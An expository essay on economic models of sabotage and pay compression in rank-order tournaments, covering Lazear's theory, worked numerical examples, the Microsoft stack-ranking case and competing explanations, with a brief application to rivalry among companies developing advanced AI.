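# Sabotage and prize compression in rank-order tournaments, and what they imply for AI rivalry

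## Rank-order tournaments, prize spreads and the meaning of sabotage

When Ana and Ben compete for a single promotion, Ana can get ahead by doing better work or by making Ben's work worse. Either can win her the promotion because it goes to whoever performs better, regardless of the margin. Economists call this a rank-order tournament, meaning a pay scheme or competition in which rewards depend on how contestants rank and not on how much each produces. The prize spread is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. Compression narrows that spread by lowering the winner's prize, raising the loser's, or both. In a winner-take-all contest the loser gets nothing, so the spread equals the whole prize.

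The economist Edward Lazear included both ways of winning in one theory of pay. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), he argued that when firms reward workers by comparing them with each other, some pay compression is efficient because it reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm, which he called "industrial politics". Economists have since applied the same reasoning to sport, elections, lobbying and war.

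### Why firms pay by rank

A firm that wants output could pay a piece rate, a set amount per unit, but many firms pay by rank instead. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) gives the standard explanation, and most later models of sabotage build on its model.

Part of the explanation is measurement. A piece rate requires measuring each worker's output, while a tournament requires only ranking the workers, which is often easier. Sales staff produce countable sales, so firms typically pay them by the piece. Nobody can measure how much each candidate for chief executive would add to a company's profits, but the firm can watch the candidates in more junior jobs and judge who did best. Lazear and Rosen used this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. The salary is a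 prize that motivates everyone who spends years trying to win it.

Tournaments also filter out luck that affects everyone equally. Suppose a recession cuts the output of both Ana and Ben, or their supervisor marks everybody harshly. Both would lose income under a piece rate, but the shock doesn't affect who wins a tournament because it lowers both scores and leaves their order unchanged. However, each contestant in a tournament also bears the other's private luck. If private luck has variance $\sigma^2$ and the common shock has variance $\sigma_c^2$, the piece-rate worker faces noise of $\sigma^2 + \sigma_c^2$ and the tournament contestant faces $2\sigma^2$. A large common shock therefore favours the tournament if workers dislike risk.

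However, Lazear and Rosen found no general rule for which scheme risk-averse workers would prefer. In their sample calculations, which left out common shocks, workers with a lot of other income preferred the tournament across a much wider range of luck than workers with little.

### The contestant's payoff

The core of the model is short. Ana's output is her productive effort plus luck, and so is Ben's. Productive effort here means any costly action that raises one's own output, including years spent acquiring skill. Before the contest starts, the firm fixes a prize $W_1$ for the winner and a smaller prize $W_2$ for the loser. Ana's expected payoff is then

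$$W_2 + P\,(W_1 - W_2) - C(e).$$

She gets the loser's prize whatever happens, and with probability $P$ she also gets the prize spread, $W_1 - W_2$. From this she subtracts $C(e)$, her cost of effort $e$, which rises faster the harder she works.

Luck enters through $P$. Ana wins if her lead in effort is larger than Ben's lead in luck. When the two are evenly matched, a little extra effort matters only in those cases where luck would have left them almost level. Write $g(0)$ for how likely such near-ties are (formally, the density at zero of the difference between their luck). Ana keeps adding effort until the last unit costs her exactly what it brings in:

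$$C'(e) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0).$$

Here $C'(e)$ is the cost of one more unit of effort. The prizes enter the right-hand side only through their spread, so raising both by the same amount makes the job more attractive but gives nobody a reason to work harder. A noisier contest produces fewer near-ties, so the firm needs a larger spread to get the same effort. Ben faces the same problem and picks the same effort, so each of them has an even chance and luck alone decides who wins, even though both work hard.

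A tournament can therefore match a piece rate. Let $V$ be the market value of a unit of output. Competition for workers forces firms to pay out in prizes the average value of what workers produce, and to choose the spread that leaves workers best off after the cost of effort. That spread is $V/g(0)$. It leads workers to raise their effort until its marginal cost equals $V$, as they would under a piece rate of $V$. This result requires workers to be equal in ability and risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average income. When stronger and weaker workers meet at random in one contest, one group generally works too much and the other too little.

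Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of output is worth £1,000, effort $e$ costs the worker £5$e^2$, and luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 units. The efficient effort is 100 units, which costs the worker £50,000 and produces £100,000 of output. To induce this effort, the firm must pay the winner about £171,000 and the loser about £29,000, a spread of about £142,000, even though both work equally hard.

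If luck is halved, the formula gives a spread of about £71,000 and a loser's prize of about £64,600. The contest no longer works, because Ana would net £50,000 on average by working but £64,600 by doing nothing and losing. Lazear and Rosen state in a footnote that such contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part.

In this model, Ana cannot affect Ben's output, so compressing the prize spread below the efficient level reduces effort and gives the firm nothing in exchange. With no spread at all, effort disappears. Lazear and Rosen likewise note that if workers agreed to pool their prizes, nobody would put in any effort and the firm would go bankrupt. Any argument for compression must therefore rely on something the 1981 model leaves out.

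### What counts as sabotage

What it leaves out is the other way to win. Lazear's definition of sabotage, as Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, quote it, covers "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output of another". For contests in general the word needs a motive as well: sabotage is costly action that lowers a rival's performance, taken to improve one's own chance of winning. In their survey of the field, Chowdhury and Gürtler write the payoff of a contestant who has both options as

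$$W_2 + p(e, s)\,(W_1 - W_2) - c(e, s),$$

where $s$ stands for sabotage. The function $p(e,s)$ is a contest success function, a rule that turns everyone's effort and sabotage into each contestant's probability of winning. The cost $c(e,s)$ now includes the trouble of carrying out the sabotage and of hiding it, along with the punishment that follows if someone finds out.

Most models of sabotage subtract the harm from the rival's output. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) describes others in which the saboteur raises the rival's cost of production or makes the prize worth less to the rival.

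Cheating is not always sabotage. If Ana reports sales that she never made, she is cheating, but she inflates her own score without damaging Ben's work. The prize spread also gives her a reason to do this, so compression should discourage it. Breaking the rules in order to harm a rival is both cheating and sabotage.

Punishment has a different motive, which is to enforce a norm. Suppose Ben skips the safety checks that everyone has agreed to do, and Ana reports him even though doing so leaves her worse off and no promotion is at stake. Chowdhury and Gürtler warn that the line between punishment and sabotage blurs when a powerful contestant decides the norm, because that contestant can then remove a rival by "punishing" them. Ana might also act out of spite, spoiling Ben's work because she dislikes him, even if he has broken no norm and the promotion has already gone to someone else. Economists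 study spite with "money-burning" games, in which players can destroy one another's winnings without gaining anything. Changing the prize spread doesn't directly affect either motive, because neither depends on winning the prize.

Refusing to help is the hardest case. Ana may turn down Ben's request to check his figures because she is behind on her own deadline, which is ordinary self-management. But she may also turn it down because he is her rival, and then the effect on rank is the same as if she had damaged his work, because rank depends only on the gap between their outputs. If her advice would have added five units to his output, he ends up five units short whether she withholds it or gives it and then secretly ruins five units of his work. The firm loses the same amount either way.

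Sabotage takes effort and carries a risk of discovery, while staying silent takes no effort and usually breaks no rule. Lazear's phrase about costly actions therefore fits withheld help rather poorly, but economists have mostly stretched the term "sabotage" to cover it. Amegashie counts hiding information from a fellow contestant as sabotage when workers are supposed to share it, and Chowdhury and Gürtler treat help and sabotage as opposites because help raises a rival's performance and sabotage lowers it. This broad usage seems right as an account of incentives, but it makes a measured drop in helpfulness weaker evidence of deliberate damage than it may sound.

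### Microsoft's ranking system

The first example Chowdhury and Gürtler list is Microsoft, which for years graded its employees against each other under a system called stack ranking. The journalist Kurt Eichenwald described it in a 2012 *Vanity Fair* article that WSHU's *Microsoft Vs. Medium* (2013) quotes at length. Every unit had to place a certain percentage of its employees in each of five grades, from top performers to poor ones. Under forced ranking, one employee could move up a category only if another moved out (Fortune, 2015).

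An unnamed Microsoft engineer told Eichenwald that people responsible for features would "openly sabotage other people's efforts". The engineer stayed courteous but withheld just enough information to keep colleagues from getting ahead in the rankings. Executives said that strong developers also avoided working with other strong developers so they would face weaker competition, a response the simple model doesn't include.

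The evidence for this famous case is thin. The claim about sabotage and withheld information comes from one anonymous engineer, and Chowdhury and Gürtler quote the same engineer, so their account is not independent evidence. Better support for the general picture comes from David Auerbach, who worked at Microsoft from 1998 to 2003 and both gave and received these evaluations. In a *Slate* article that Gruber (2013) excerpts, Auerbach wrote that the system was even more toxic for innovation, integrity and morale than the press had reported. Chowdhury and Gürtler write that Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, introduced the ranking, but Auerbach points out that it predated him.

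Microsoft ended stack ranking on 12 November 2013, when Lisa Brummel, the head of human resources, told employees of the change by e-mail (Miller, 2013, *'Stack Ranking' Ends at Microsoft, Generating Heated Debate*). In the e-mail, which GeekWire printed, she said Microsoft was abolishing both the curve and the ratings, with the transition starting that day, and would judge performance partly by what people contributed to others' success. Brummel told GeekWire that forced distribution had not been producing the teamwork the company wanted.

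Managers still had to divide a limited budget, so a larger bonus for one person could leave less for another. Removing the fixed grades and rewarding help was a different remedy from compressing pay, and Microsoft promised in the same e-mail that the most effective employees would keep receiving "truly great compensation". The company was also reorganising all its divisions that year, so any later change in how colleagues treated each other would be hard to attribute to the review system alone. Bigger rewards can widen a prize spread even without a curve. More recently, Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'* (2026) reported on a memo changing the pay rules in Microsoft's Azure cloud division as competition in AI heats up.

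### From coworkers to rivals without an employer

In the payoff with sabotage, the prize spread multiplies the probability of winning, and both effort and sabotage raise that probability. A smaller spread should therefore weaken the motive for both. Whether reducing the spread is worthwhile depends on how fast each falls and how much damage the sabotage was doing.

An employer is well placed to strike this bargain because it sets the prizes and owns the output that Ana destroys. Companies racing to build advanced AI, and the states that back them, have no such employer. Chowdhury and Gürtler note in a footnote that some contests, including war, have no designer at all. In those contests, the contestants take the prizes as given, and a saboteur may lose nothing when a rival's work is ruined. Proposals for benefit-sharing, under which those who gain most from advanced AI would give others part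 of the money or access, would compress the prize spread through agreement among the contestants or outside pressure. The questions to settle are whether a smaller spread reduces sabotage, how much it also reduces productive effort, and whether the answer still holds when no one above the rivals sets the prizes.

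## Lazear's model of pay compression

Personnel managers often argue that similar pay reduces conflict among workers. Lazear opened his 1989 paper by doubting this, since equal pay could just as easily damage morale. If Ana produces twice as much as Ben but earns only 5 per cent more, she is the one with a grievance, and losing her would hurt the firm more than losing Ben. A firm that wants harmony still has to decide whose feelings should count for more. Dutcher and colleagues (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*, describe a continuing debate among managers over whether teams should work under cooperative or competitive incentives.

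Lazear argues that a firm that pays by rank can gain from compressing pay because a smaller gap gives workers less reason to harm each other. This holds even if workers care only about money and effort and don't mind inequality. On this account, the managers are right to compress pay, but their reason for doing so is incomplete.

Five years earlier, Ronald Dye's three-page note *The Trouble with Tournaments* (1984) listed four weaknesses of tournaments. Handicapping workers fairly is hard when they differ in ability, and tournaments become unstable when other pay schemes appear alongside them. Contestants may also agree to slack together, and most jobs have several kinds of output, which makes it hard to name a winner. Sources differ on who first raised sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler name Dye and Lazear together as the first economists to account for destructive behaviour in contests. Lazear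 and Shaw (2007), in *Personnel Economics*, credit Dye with the point about collusion and Lazear with sabotage. Dye's abstract fits their version, since it mentions collusion and not sabotage, though Lazear was describing his own work. Lazear turned the concern about sabotage into a result about pay.

### Two workers who can harm each other

A simplified version of Lazear's argument needs only two identical workers and specific formulas for their costs. Ana's output is her own effort, minus the damage from Ben's sabotage, plus luck:

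$$q_A = e_A - t\,s_B + \text{luck}_A.$$

Here $e$ is effort, $s$ is sabotage, and $t$ is the output a victim loses for each unit of sabotage. Ben's output has the same form. Effort costs a worker $e^2/2$ and sabotage costs $k s^2/2$, so each further unit of either costs more than the last. A large $k$ means sabotage is costly, perhaps because supervisors watch closely or workers feel bad about it.

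Ana wins if $q_A$ is larger than $q_B$. Collecting her choices on one side and Ben's on the other, she wins if

$$(e_A + t\,s_A) - (e_B + t\,s_B) > \text{luck}_B - \text{luck}_A.$$

Her sabotage now appears alongside her effort, and one unit of it helps her win exactly as much as $t$ units of honest work.

Write $W$ for the prize spread and $g$ for the likelihood of a near-tie, which was $g(0)$ in the model without sabotage. Ana chooses her effort exactly as she did there. One more unit is worth $gW$ to her and costs her $e$, so she stops when

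$$e = gW.$$

One more unit of sabotage raises her chance by $tg$, which is worth $tgW$, and it costs her $ks$. She stops when

$$s = \frac{t\,gW}{k}.$$

Workers choose effort and sabotage so that, for each, the marginal gain in the probability of winning, multiplied by the prize spread, equals the marginal cost. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the same rule for contests in general. A wider spread raises both effort and sabotage.

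Ben faces the same problem and makes the same choices, so the sabotage cancels out and each worker still has an even chance of winning. A worker who stopped alone would be less likely to win, so both continue. The firm loses output from both of them.

### The employer's best spread

To find the best spread, it helps to know what fraction of the work sabotage destroys. Each worker produces $e$ and loses $t s$, which equals $t^2/k$ times $e$ by the formulas above, so the fraction is $a = t^2/k$. If $a$ is 0.25, rivals destroy a quarter of what each worker makes.

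Let $x = gW$, the reward for one more unit of effort, and let a unit of output be worth 1. Each worker then puts in effort $x$, of which $x(1-a)$ survives as output. Effort costs the worker $x^2/2$ and sabotage costs a further $a x^2/2$. The surplus per worker, meaning output minus the costs of producing and destroying it, is

$$x(1-a) - \frac{x^2(1+a)}{2}.$$

Sabotage enters this expression twice. It lowers the output that a wider spread brings in, and it raises the cost that workers bear to get it. Widening the spread a little adds $1-a$ in output and $x(1+a)$ in costs, so the best point is where these are equal:

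$$x = \frac{1-a}{1+a}.$$

Take $g = 0.01$, so one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. Without sabotage, $a$ is zero, the best $x$ is 1, and the best spread is 100. If rivals destroy a quarter of each other's work, the best $x$ falls to 0.6 and the best spread to 60.

| Per worker | No sabotage possible, spread 100 | Sabotage possible, spread 100 | Sabotage possible, spread 60 |
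|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Output destroyed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Output left | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Cost to the worker | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| Surplus | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.225 |

If we counted only the lost output, the best spread would drop from 100 to 75. The further drop to 60 comes from the effort workers put into sabotage.

The same scaling applies to the contest between Ana and Ben in which a unit of output was worth £1,000 and the best spread was about £142,000. If each now destroys a quarter of the other's work, the best spread falls to about £85,000. At the old spread, each would earn £75,000 on average and bear costs of £62,500, leaving £12,500. At the new one, each earns £45,000 on average and bears costs of £22,500, leaving £22,500. Average pay drops by 40 per cent, but each is £10,000 better off on average. Nearly all of the compression comes from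 cutting the winner's prize from about £146,000 to about £87,500.

The table also shows that compression cuts output from 0.75 to 0.45, and the firm gains because costs fall by even more. When managers say that harmony is good for productivity, they usually mean that it raises output. For compression to do that, sabotage would have to respond to the spread more sharply than effort does, as it might if everyone were already working close to their limit.

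Compression also recovers only part of the loss. Sabotage cuts the surplus from 0.5 to 0.125, and the best spread raises it only to 0.225. The surplus that compression can achieve shrinks as rivalry becomes more destructive. When $a$ is one third, a spread of 100 yields no surplus. When $a$ is one half, the best spread is about 33 and yields only 0.083. At $a = 1$, sabotage destroys everything that effort creates, whatever the spread, so no tournament yields a surplus.

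An employer who could measure output cheaply would do better to pay a piece rate than to run a tournament. At a rate of 1 per unit, Ana would put in the same effort of 1 and gain nothing by harming Ben, and the surplus would be 0.5. So with $a$ at 0.25, even a well-compressed tournament is worth running only if measuring output would cost more than 0.275 per worker. Sabotage therefore makes tournaments considerably less attractive to employers than they appear in Lazear and Rosen's model.

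### Two assumptions that matter

Rivals in this example destroy a quarter of each other's work whether the spread is 100 or 60, because compression reduces effort and sabotage in the same proportion. This result comes from assuming that the first bit of sabotage costs a worker almost nothing, and real workers may hesitate more. Suppose, with $t = 1$ and $k = 4$, that every unit of sabotage also carries a flat cost of 0.6, for guilt or the fear of dismissal. Nobody then sabotages anyone until the spread passes 60. The best spread is still 60, but it now eliminates sabotage and produces a surplus of 0.42, compared with 0.32 at a spread of 100. Compression looks much more attractive if workers have such a threshold, but theory alone can't establish whether they do.

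The result also depends on who bears the costs. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, analyse a very similar contest but give the employer the opposite advice. Three agents compete for one winner's prize, and each agent's sabotage hits both of the others. Every extra unit of prize spread adds $7/24$ of a unit of effort and $1/12$ of a unit of sabotage from each agent. Since each agent has two rivals, sabotage destroys $4/24$ of a unit for every $7/24$ produced. More than half of the work is wasted, yet the employer does best by choosing the widest spread available.

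The difference comes from the wage bill. Harbring and Irlenbusch's employer pays out one of two fixed sums, however unequally she divides it, and keeps a return on whatever output is left after sabotage. The agents bear the costs of effort and sabotage, and they have no other employer to go to. In Lazear and Rosen's labour market, firms compete for workers, so a firm that runs an exhausting contest has to pay more to fill its jobs. Lazear and Shaw similarly argue that people who work 80 or 90 hours a week require very high pay, and that at some point the extra output no longer covers it.

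Lazear's case for compression therefore requires both that contestants can sabotage one another and that whoever sets the spread pays for the waste. An employer whose workers can't leave will tolerate a great deal of sabotage, as long as effort creates more than the sabotage destroys. *Do Output-Dependent Prizes Alleviate the Sabotage Problem in Tournaments?* (2022) summarises Lazear's theorem as a smaller optimal spread when contestants can sabotage one another. That is correct for the firm he had in mind, but not for contests in general.

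### Whose pay to compress

Within such a firm, Lazear found that some pay compression is efficient among workers who compete with each other for reward and can affect each other's work. The argument doesn't favour equal pay for everyone in the firm. A cleaner and a chief executive may work in the same building, but the cleaner gains nothing by spoiling the chief executive's work, because no ranking compares the two. The gap between their pay may be objectionable on other grounds, but it gives neither of them a reason for sabotage.

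Candidates for the top job fit the model better, and they face some of the widest pay spreads. Jeffrey Immelt earned $1 million in base pay as a vice-president of General Electric and $2.75 million in his first year as its chief executive. Lazear and Shaw explain the increase as a tournament prize. Immelt's two main rivals were Bob Nardelli and Jim McNerney. Nardelli later said he had wanted to win, but not at the others' expense. A runner-up could be expected to say this, so it is little evidence of how the three behaved.

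The two losing candidates at General Electric, Nardelli and McNerney, left to run Home Depot and 3M. Their losing prize was therefore the best job they could get elsewhere, which was far better than staying on as a vice-president. Good outside offers compress the spread between the winning and losing prizes even if the employer changes nothing, so an economist who looked only at General Electric's payroll would overestimate what the three candidates had at stake.

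Lazear also proposed keeping rivals apart. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of employees in different locations, who find it harder to affect each other's performance than colleagues in the same office do. In the simplified model, distance lowers $t$, the damage each unit of sabotage does. Because $a$ depends on the square of $t$, halving $t$ cuts $a$ from 0.25 to about 0.06, raises the best spread from 60 to about 88 and lifts the surplus from 0.225 to about 0.41. Doubling the cost of sabotage through closer supervision would raise the surplus only to 0.34.

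Halving $t$ weakens sabotage in two ways. Each act does half the damage, and workers commit half as many acts because each one improves the saboteur's chances by half as much. Separation is therefore a substitute for compression, since a firm that can separate its contestants can pay them much more unequally.

The model leaves out some drawbacks of separating rivals. If Ana can reach Ben's figures to ruin them, she can also check them for mistakes, and moving her to another city prevents both. Distance also makes the comparison less reliable, because a slump in Ana's city would count against her and not against Ben. With more luck that affects only one of them, the firm would need a larger pay spread to get the same effort. Separation suits work that people do alone under similar conditions, such as selling the same product in similar districts. It works poorly for a team of engineers building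 one system, who have the most opportunities to help and harm each other.

### Hawks and doves

So far the workers have been identical. Lazear also considered a workforce of aggressive "hawks" and cooperative "doves", who differ, as Harbring and Irlenbusch note, in the marginal cost of sabotage, which is lower for hawks. Chowdhury and Gürtler report Lazear's conclusion that people have no incentive to select themselves into the contests designed for their type. The labour market therefore can't be relied on to sort hawks into firms that compress pay and doves into firms that can safely offer large prizes.

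The earlier numbers show why. Suppose hawks are the workers who destroy a quarter of a rival's output, and doves never sabotage. An all-hawk firm sets a spread of 60 and each hawk ends up with 0.225, while an all-dove firm sets a spread of 100 and each dove ends up with 0.5.

Suppose a hawk joins the dove firm, which still pays as though all its workers were doves. The hawk works as hard as the others and adds a quarter of a unit of sabotage. This raises its chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 0.25 with a spread of 100, and the sabotage costs 0.125. The hawk nets 0.625, nearly three times what it would get among other hawks and more than any dove gets. The dove competing against it gets 0.25 instead of 0.5.

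A dove does not want to move to the hawk firm, where it would get 0.18. Everybody therefore applies to the dove firm, and hawks want to get in the most, because sabotage is most profitable when prizes are large and rivals are harmless.

The dove firm could deter hawks by compressing its own pay, but only by cutting the spread to about 25. Its doves would then earn about 0.217 each, slightly less than hawks earn among themselves, so the firm would lose the advantage it was trying to protect. Firms therefore have to screen applicants by other means. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention assessment centres, but add that such tests will be far from perfect because an applicant's state of mind is hard to observe.

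Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, adapted Lazear's model to study what happens when hawks and doves work together. In their version, sabotage is easier for hawks and productive effort is easier for doves, by the same factor. In a mixed pair, the hawk's heavy sabotage cancels the dove's output, and the dove's lighter sabotage cancels the hawk's smaller output, so the pair's expected output is zero. The expected output of two hawks is negative.

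Tachibanaki and Takeuchi conclude that firms should compress pay in both cases, but their assumptions imply that if output is zero or negative at every positive spread, the employer should hold no contest at all. The lack of positive output also depends heavily on the exact symmetry between doves' advantage in effort and hawks' advantage in sabotage. If the doves' advantage were slightly larger, a mixed pair would have positive output.

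Tachibanaki and Takeuchi then looked for hawks in a survey of 1,861 white-collar employees at large Japanese companies in five industries. They scored each person's hawkishness from six questions about attitudes to work, and compared the share of hawks in each industry with how widely pay varied there. Among employees in their thirties, industries with more hawks had more equal pay (a correlation of −0.51). Among those in their forties, industries with more hawks had less equal pay (+0.71). Tachibanaki and Takeuchi read this as a sign that Japanese firms compress the pay of younger workers to prevent sabotage.

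This is very weak evidence. Each correlation uses data from only five industries, so one of this size could easily arise by chance, and the theory doesn't explain why the sign should change with age. The measure of hawkishness is also doubtful. The answer that counted most towards it was expecting a promotion to a considerably higher position, which sounds more like ambition than a willingness to hurt colleagues.

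### Other explanations of equal pay

Sabotage is only one possible reason why firms pay people more equally than their productivity would suggest. David Levine proposed another at about the same time, and it is closer to what managers say. In *Cohesiveness, Productivity, and Wage Dispersion*, Levine (1987) argued that large pay gaps make a work group less cohesive, meaning that its members care less about the group's approval and so obey its norms less. If those norms favour hard work, the firm loses output. It should therefore raise the pay of its lower-paid workers above what they could get elsewhere, until the gain from greater cohesion just covers the extra wages.

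Lazear and Levine both recommend compression, and Levine cited Lazear's argument in support of his own, but their theories differ on how compression affects effort. In the simplified version of Lazear's model, it reduces both effort and sabotage, and nobody works if there is no pay gap. In Levine's model, a narrower gap makes people work harder.

About 18 worker-owned plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest paid every worker-owner the same, which makes them a good test of Lazear's model. When the tax authorities challenged their high wages, the tax courts accepted that the mills' workers were 25 to 60 per cent more productive than those elsewhere in the industry. The mills also used few supervisors. Lazear's model on its own cannot explain this, because equal pay removes the prize meant to motivate people. Shared norms can explain it, and so can ownership, because owners also receive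 part of the profit. The mills are therefore clearer evidence that prizes are not the only source of effort than they are evidence for equal pay.

Two-tier wage plans, which pay new employees less than established colleagues for the same job, distinguish the theories more clearly. Levine quotes a newspaper report that the lower-paid workers often did no more than the job required, and sometimes refused to help the higher-paid ones. The pay gap depends on when a person was hired, so nobody can win the higher wage by harming a colleague, and Lazear's mechanism predicts no effect. Resentment explains the refusals much better. A press report is weak evidence, but the case shows that unequal pay can lead to uncooperative behaviour even without a tournament.

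Levine also predicted, as Lazear's model does not, that a firm that has to pay its top workers more, for whatever reason, should pass part of the increase on to everyone else to keep the group cohesive. This fits the well-documented tendency of firms and industries that pay one occupation well to pay all of them well. Levine admitted that other theories predict this pattern too, including the idea that workers with bargaining power share in a profitable firm's gains. He also conceded that most of the field evidence for cohesion could reflect reverse causation, because success may lead a group to like its firm.

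Cohesion can hurt a firm whose workers are hostile to it, because a close-knit group is better at restricting output and bargaining for higher wages. Levine noted that such a firm may prefer to pay workers more unequally to divide them.

Neither sabotage nor cohesion explains why the best workers accept compressed pay. In bad years, some of the most skilled members of Levine's cooperatives left for ordinary mills, which paid skilled workers more. Robert Frank, whose argument Tachibanaki and Takeuchi summarise, suggested that people will give up some income to be at the top of their firm's pay scale, while those at the bottom need extra money to accept their position. Ana may stay for less than she produces because she enjoys being the best-paid person at her firm. This explanation directly addresses Lazear's original doubt without assuming sabotage or any effect of pay on effort.

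The most mundane explanation for pay compression is that firms often can't tell good workers from bad ones. Lazear and Shaw describe a firm that finds it too expensive to measure individual output, so it pays everyone a salary equal to the average product. This compresses pay completely, even though the firm isn't trying to protect morale or prevent sabotage. Commercial banks do something like this with loan officers because it takes years to find out whether a loan was good. A hedge fund can see a trader's results quickly, and if it paid all its traders the average, the best would leave for a competitor that rewarded them individually.

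The pooling explanation predicts equal pay wherever individual output is hard to see, even among people who work alone and can't harm each other. Lazear's theory predicts it where rivals work closely enough to sabotage each other, whether or not individual output is easy to see. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in teams because joint work both hides individual output and gives people access to each other's work.

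Large Japanese companies show how hard it is to separate these accounts. In the 1980s some of them paid everyone in a cohort of recruits identically for several years. Levine took this as evidence that equal pay supports cohesion, while Tachibanaki and Takeuchi took it as evidence that equal pay prevents sabotage. The policy could equally reflect how little a firm knows about new graduates. Levine also observed that employees at these companies worked for promotion, so they were still competing. Equal pay at 25 may only postpone the competition to one for prizes awarded at 45, in which case the prize spread that matters is much wider than the current differences in pay.

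Lazear and Shaw report that the share of large American firms with self-managed teams rose from 27 to 78 per cent between 1987 and 1996, which presumably gave more people the chance to help or hinder a colleague. Lazear's theory predicts more pay compression inside those teams, yet pay became more unequal within firms over roughly the same period. This doesn't refute the theory, because the inequality figures cover whole firms and not the small groups in which people compete. Firms also made more use of bonuses based on group results, which reward helping. Still, fear of sabotage can't have been the main force shaping pay in those years, and evidence for Lazear's mechanism has to come from settings where researchers can observe the pay spread, effort and sabotage separately.

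## Theoretical cases where compression does little or other remedies do more

In the two-worker version of Lazear's model, halving the prize spread halves both effort and sabotage, because each activity has its own cost function and time spent undermining a rival takes nothing from time spent working. Real workers have to fit both into one working day. If the two activities compete for the same hours, compression can reduce effort and leave sabotage unchanged.

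### When the spread does not affect sabotage

*Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen 2003) found such a case, and *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster 2006) sets out the assumptions behind it. They are that a contestant's cost depends only on the total of effort and sabotage, that every hour of work adds the same output, and that each further hour of sabotage does less damage than the one before.

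Let Ana work for $x$ hours and sabotage Ben for $s$ hours, which costs her $C(x+s)$ and costs Ben $D(s)$ units of output. As before, $W$ is the prize spread and $g$ is the likelihood of a near-tie. If an hour of work produces one unit, it is worth $gW$ to her. An hour of sabotage is worth $gW D'(s)$, where $D'(s)$ is the damage done by the last hour. Both hours cost her the same, so she divides her time until they are worth the same:

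$$gW = gW\,D'(s), \quad\text{or}\quad D'(s) = 1.$$

The prize spread determines how many hours Ana puts in altogether, but not how many she spends on sabotage, because it cancels out when she chooses between sabotage and work. She sabotages Ben until another hour of it would reduce his output only as much as an hour of work would raise hers, and she spends the rest of her time working.

Suppose $s$ hours of sabotage destroy $4\sqrt{s}$ units, so Ana stops after four hours, having destroyed eight units. At the original spread, she and Ben each put in 40 hours, of which 36 are work, and each loses 8 of the 36 units produced. If halving the spread halves their total hours to 20, each works for 16 hours and still loses 8 units. Compression has cut each person's work by 20 hours without reducing sabotage. Sabotage starts to fall only when the spread drops below a tenth of its original size, and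 by then neither of them does any work.

Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that this result holds only under very restrictive assumptions, and Amegashie traces it to the assumption that effort has constant returns. If long hours make people less productive, cutting them makes each remaining hour of work more valuable compared with sabotage, so sabotage falls too. The exact result is therefore a special case, but compression will still have little effect on sabotage wherever the returns to work are nearly constant and the easy opportunities for damage soon run out.

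Amegashie also describes a model of his own with the opposite result. Contestants first choose whether to raise each other's cost of effort, and then compete. Raising the prize increases only effort until the prize reaches a threshold, after which it increases only sabotage. An employer who compressed the prize to that threshold would eliminate sabotage without losing any effort. In theory, then, compression can reduce mostly effort, mostly sabotage, or both in proportion, depending on how their costs and returns are related.

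### Whom contestants target

With only two contestants, Ana has only one person to sabotage. With three or more, she has to choose a target. In Chen's model, more able contestants attract more attacks, so the best candidate may not have the best chance of promotion. According to Münster, ability in that model means a relative advantage in productive work, so the main target isn't necessarily the person with the highest expected output.

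Münster reached a starker result by assuming that each unit of sabotage destroys the same amount of output, however much the victim has already lost. Ana, Ben and a third colleague, Cara, compete for one promotion. Each has separate, steadily rising costs of effort and sabotage, and both activities cost Ben and Cara a third more than they cost Ana. At one prize spread, Ana produces 120 units and the others produce 90 each. Ben and Cara direct most of their sabotage at Ana, who loses 70 units, while they lose 40 each. All three then have an expected output of 50 and a one-in-three chance of promotion.

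If Ana were still ahead, Ben could do better by sabotaging her more and Cara less, so the attacks shift until nobody is ahead. Ana also bears a third more cost than either rival, because she works and sabotages more for the same chance of winning. She may therefore prefer not to compete, and the firm would then promote one of its weaker candidates. In this example, her advantage disappears completely unless the others' costs are more than 1.6 times hers, in which case she stays ahead even though Ben and Cara aim all their sabotage at her.

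Compression reduces sabotage here but doesn't make the firm any better at finding its best candidate. Halving the spread halves every number in the example, so each contestant ends up with 25 units and still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

### One winner or one loser

The prize structure determines whom contestants sabotage. Yumoto's *Who is target of sabotage?* (2003), as Chowdhury and Gürtler report it, considered a contest in which everyone but the last-placed contestant receives the same winning prize. Contestants then sabotage weak rivals, because they only need someone else to finish last.

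Suppose that, before any sabotage, Ana expects to produce 60 units, Ben 50 and Cara 40, and that each person's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Taking one unit from Ana raises Ben's chance of finishing first by about 1.95 percentage points, while taking one from Cara raises it by only 0.24 points. Ben is as likely to be nearly level with Cara as with Ana, but when he is level with Cara, Ana is usually ahead of both, so beating Cara doesn't win him the contest. If Ben instead wants to avoid finishing last, the two figures are swapped.

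The following prize schemes all cost the firm £150,000, and the gap between the top and bottom prizes is always £60,000.

| Prizes for first, second and third | Ben's gain from one more unit of his own output | Ben's gain from taking one unit from Ana | Ben's gain from taking one unit from Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| £90,000, £30,000, £30,000 | £1,320 | £1,170 | £145 |
| £80,000, £50,000, £20,000 | £1,320 | £660 | £660 |
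| £70,000, £70,000, £10,000 | £1,320 | £145 | £1,170 |

Ben's reward for work is the same under all three schemes, but his preferred target changes. With one winner, Ben and Cara both target Ana. With one loser, Ana and Ben both target Cara, and nobody has much reason to sabotage Ana. Knowing the size of the spread is therefore not enough to predict whom Ben would sabotage.

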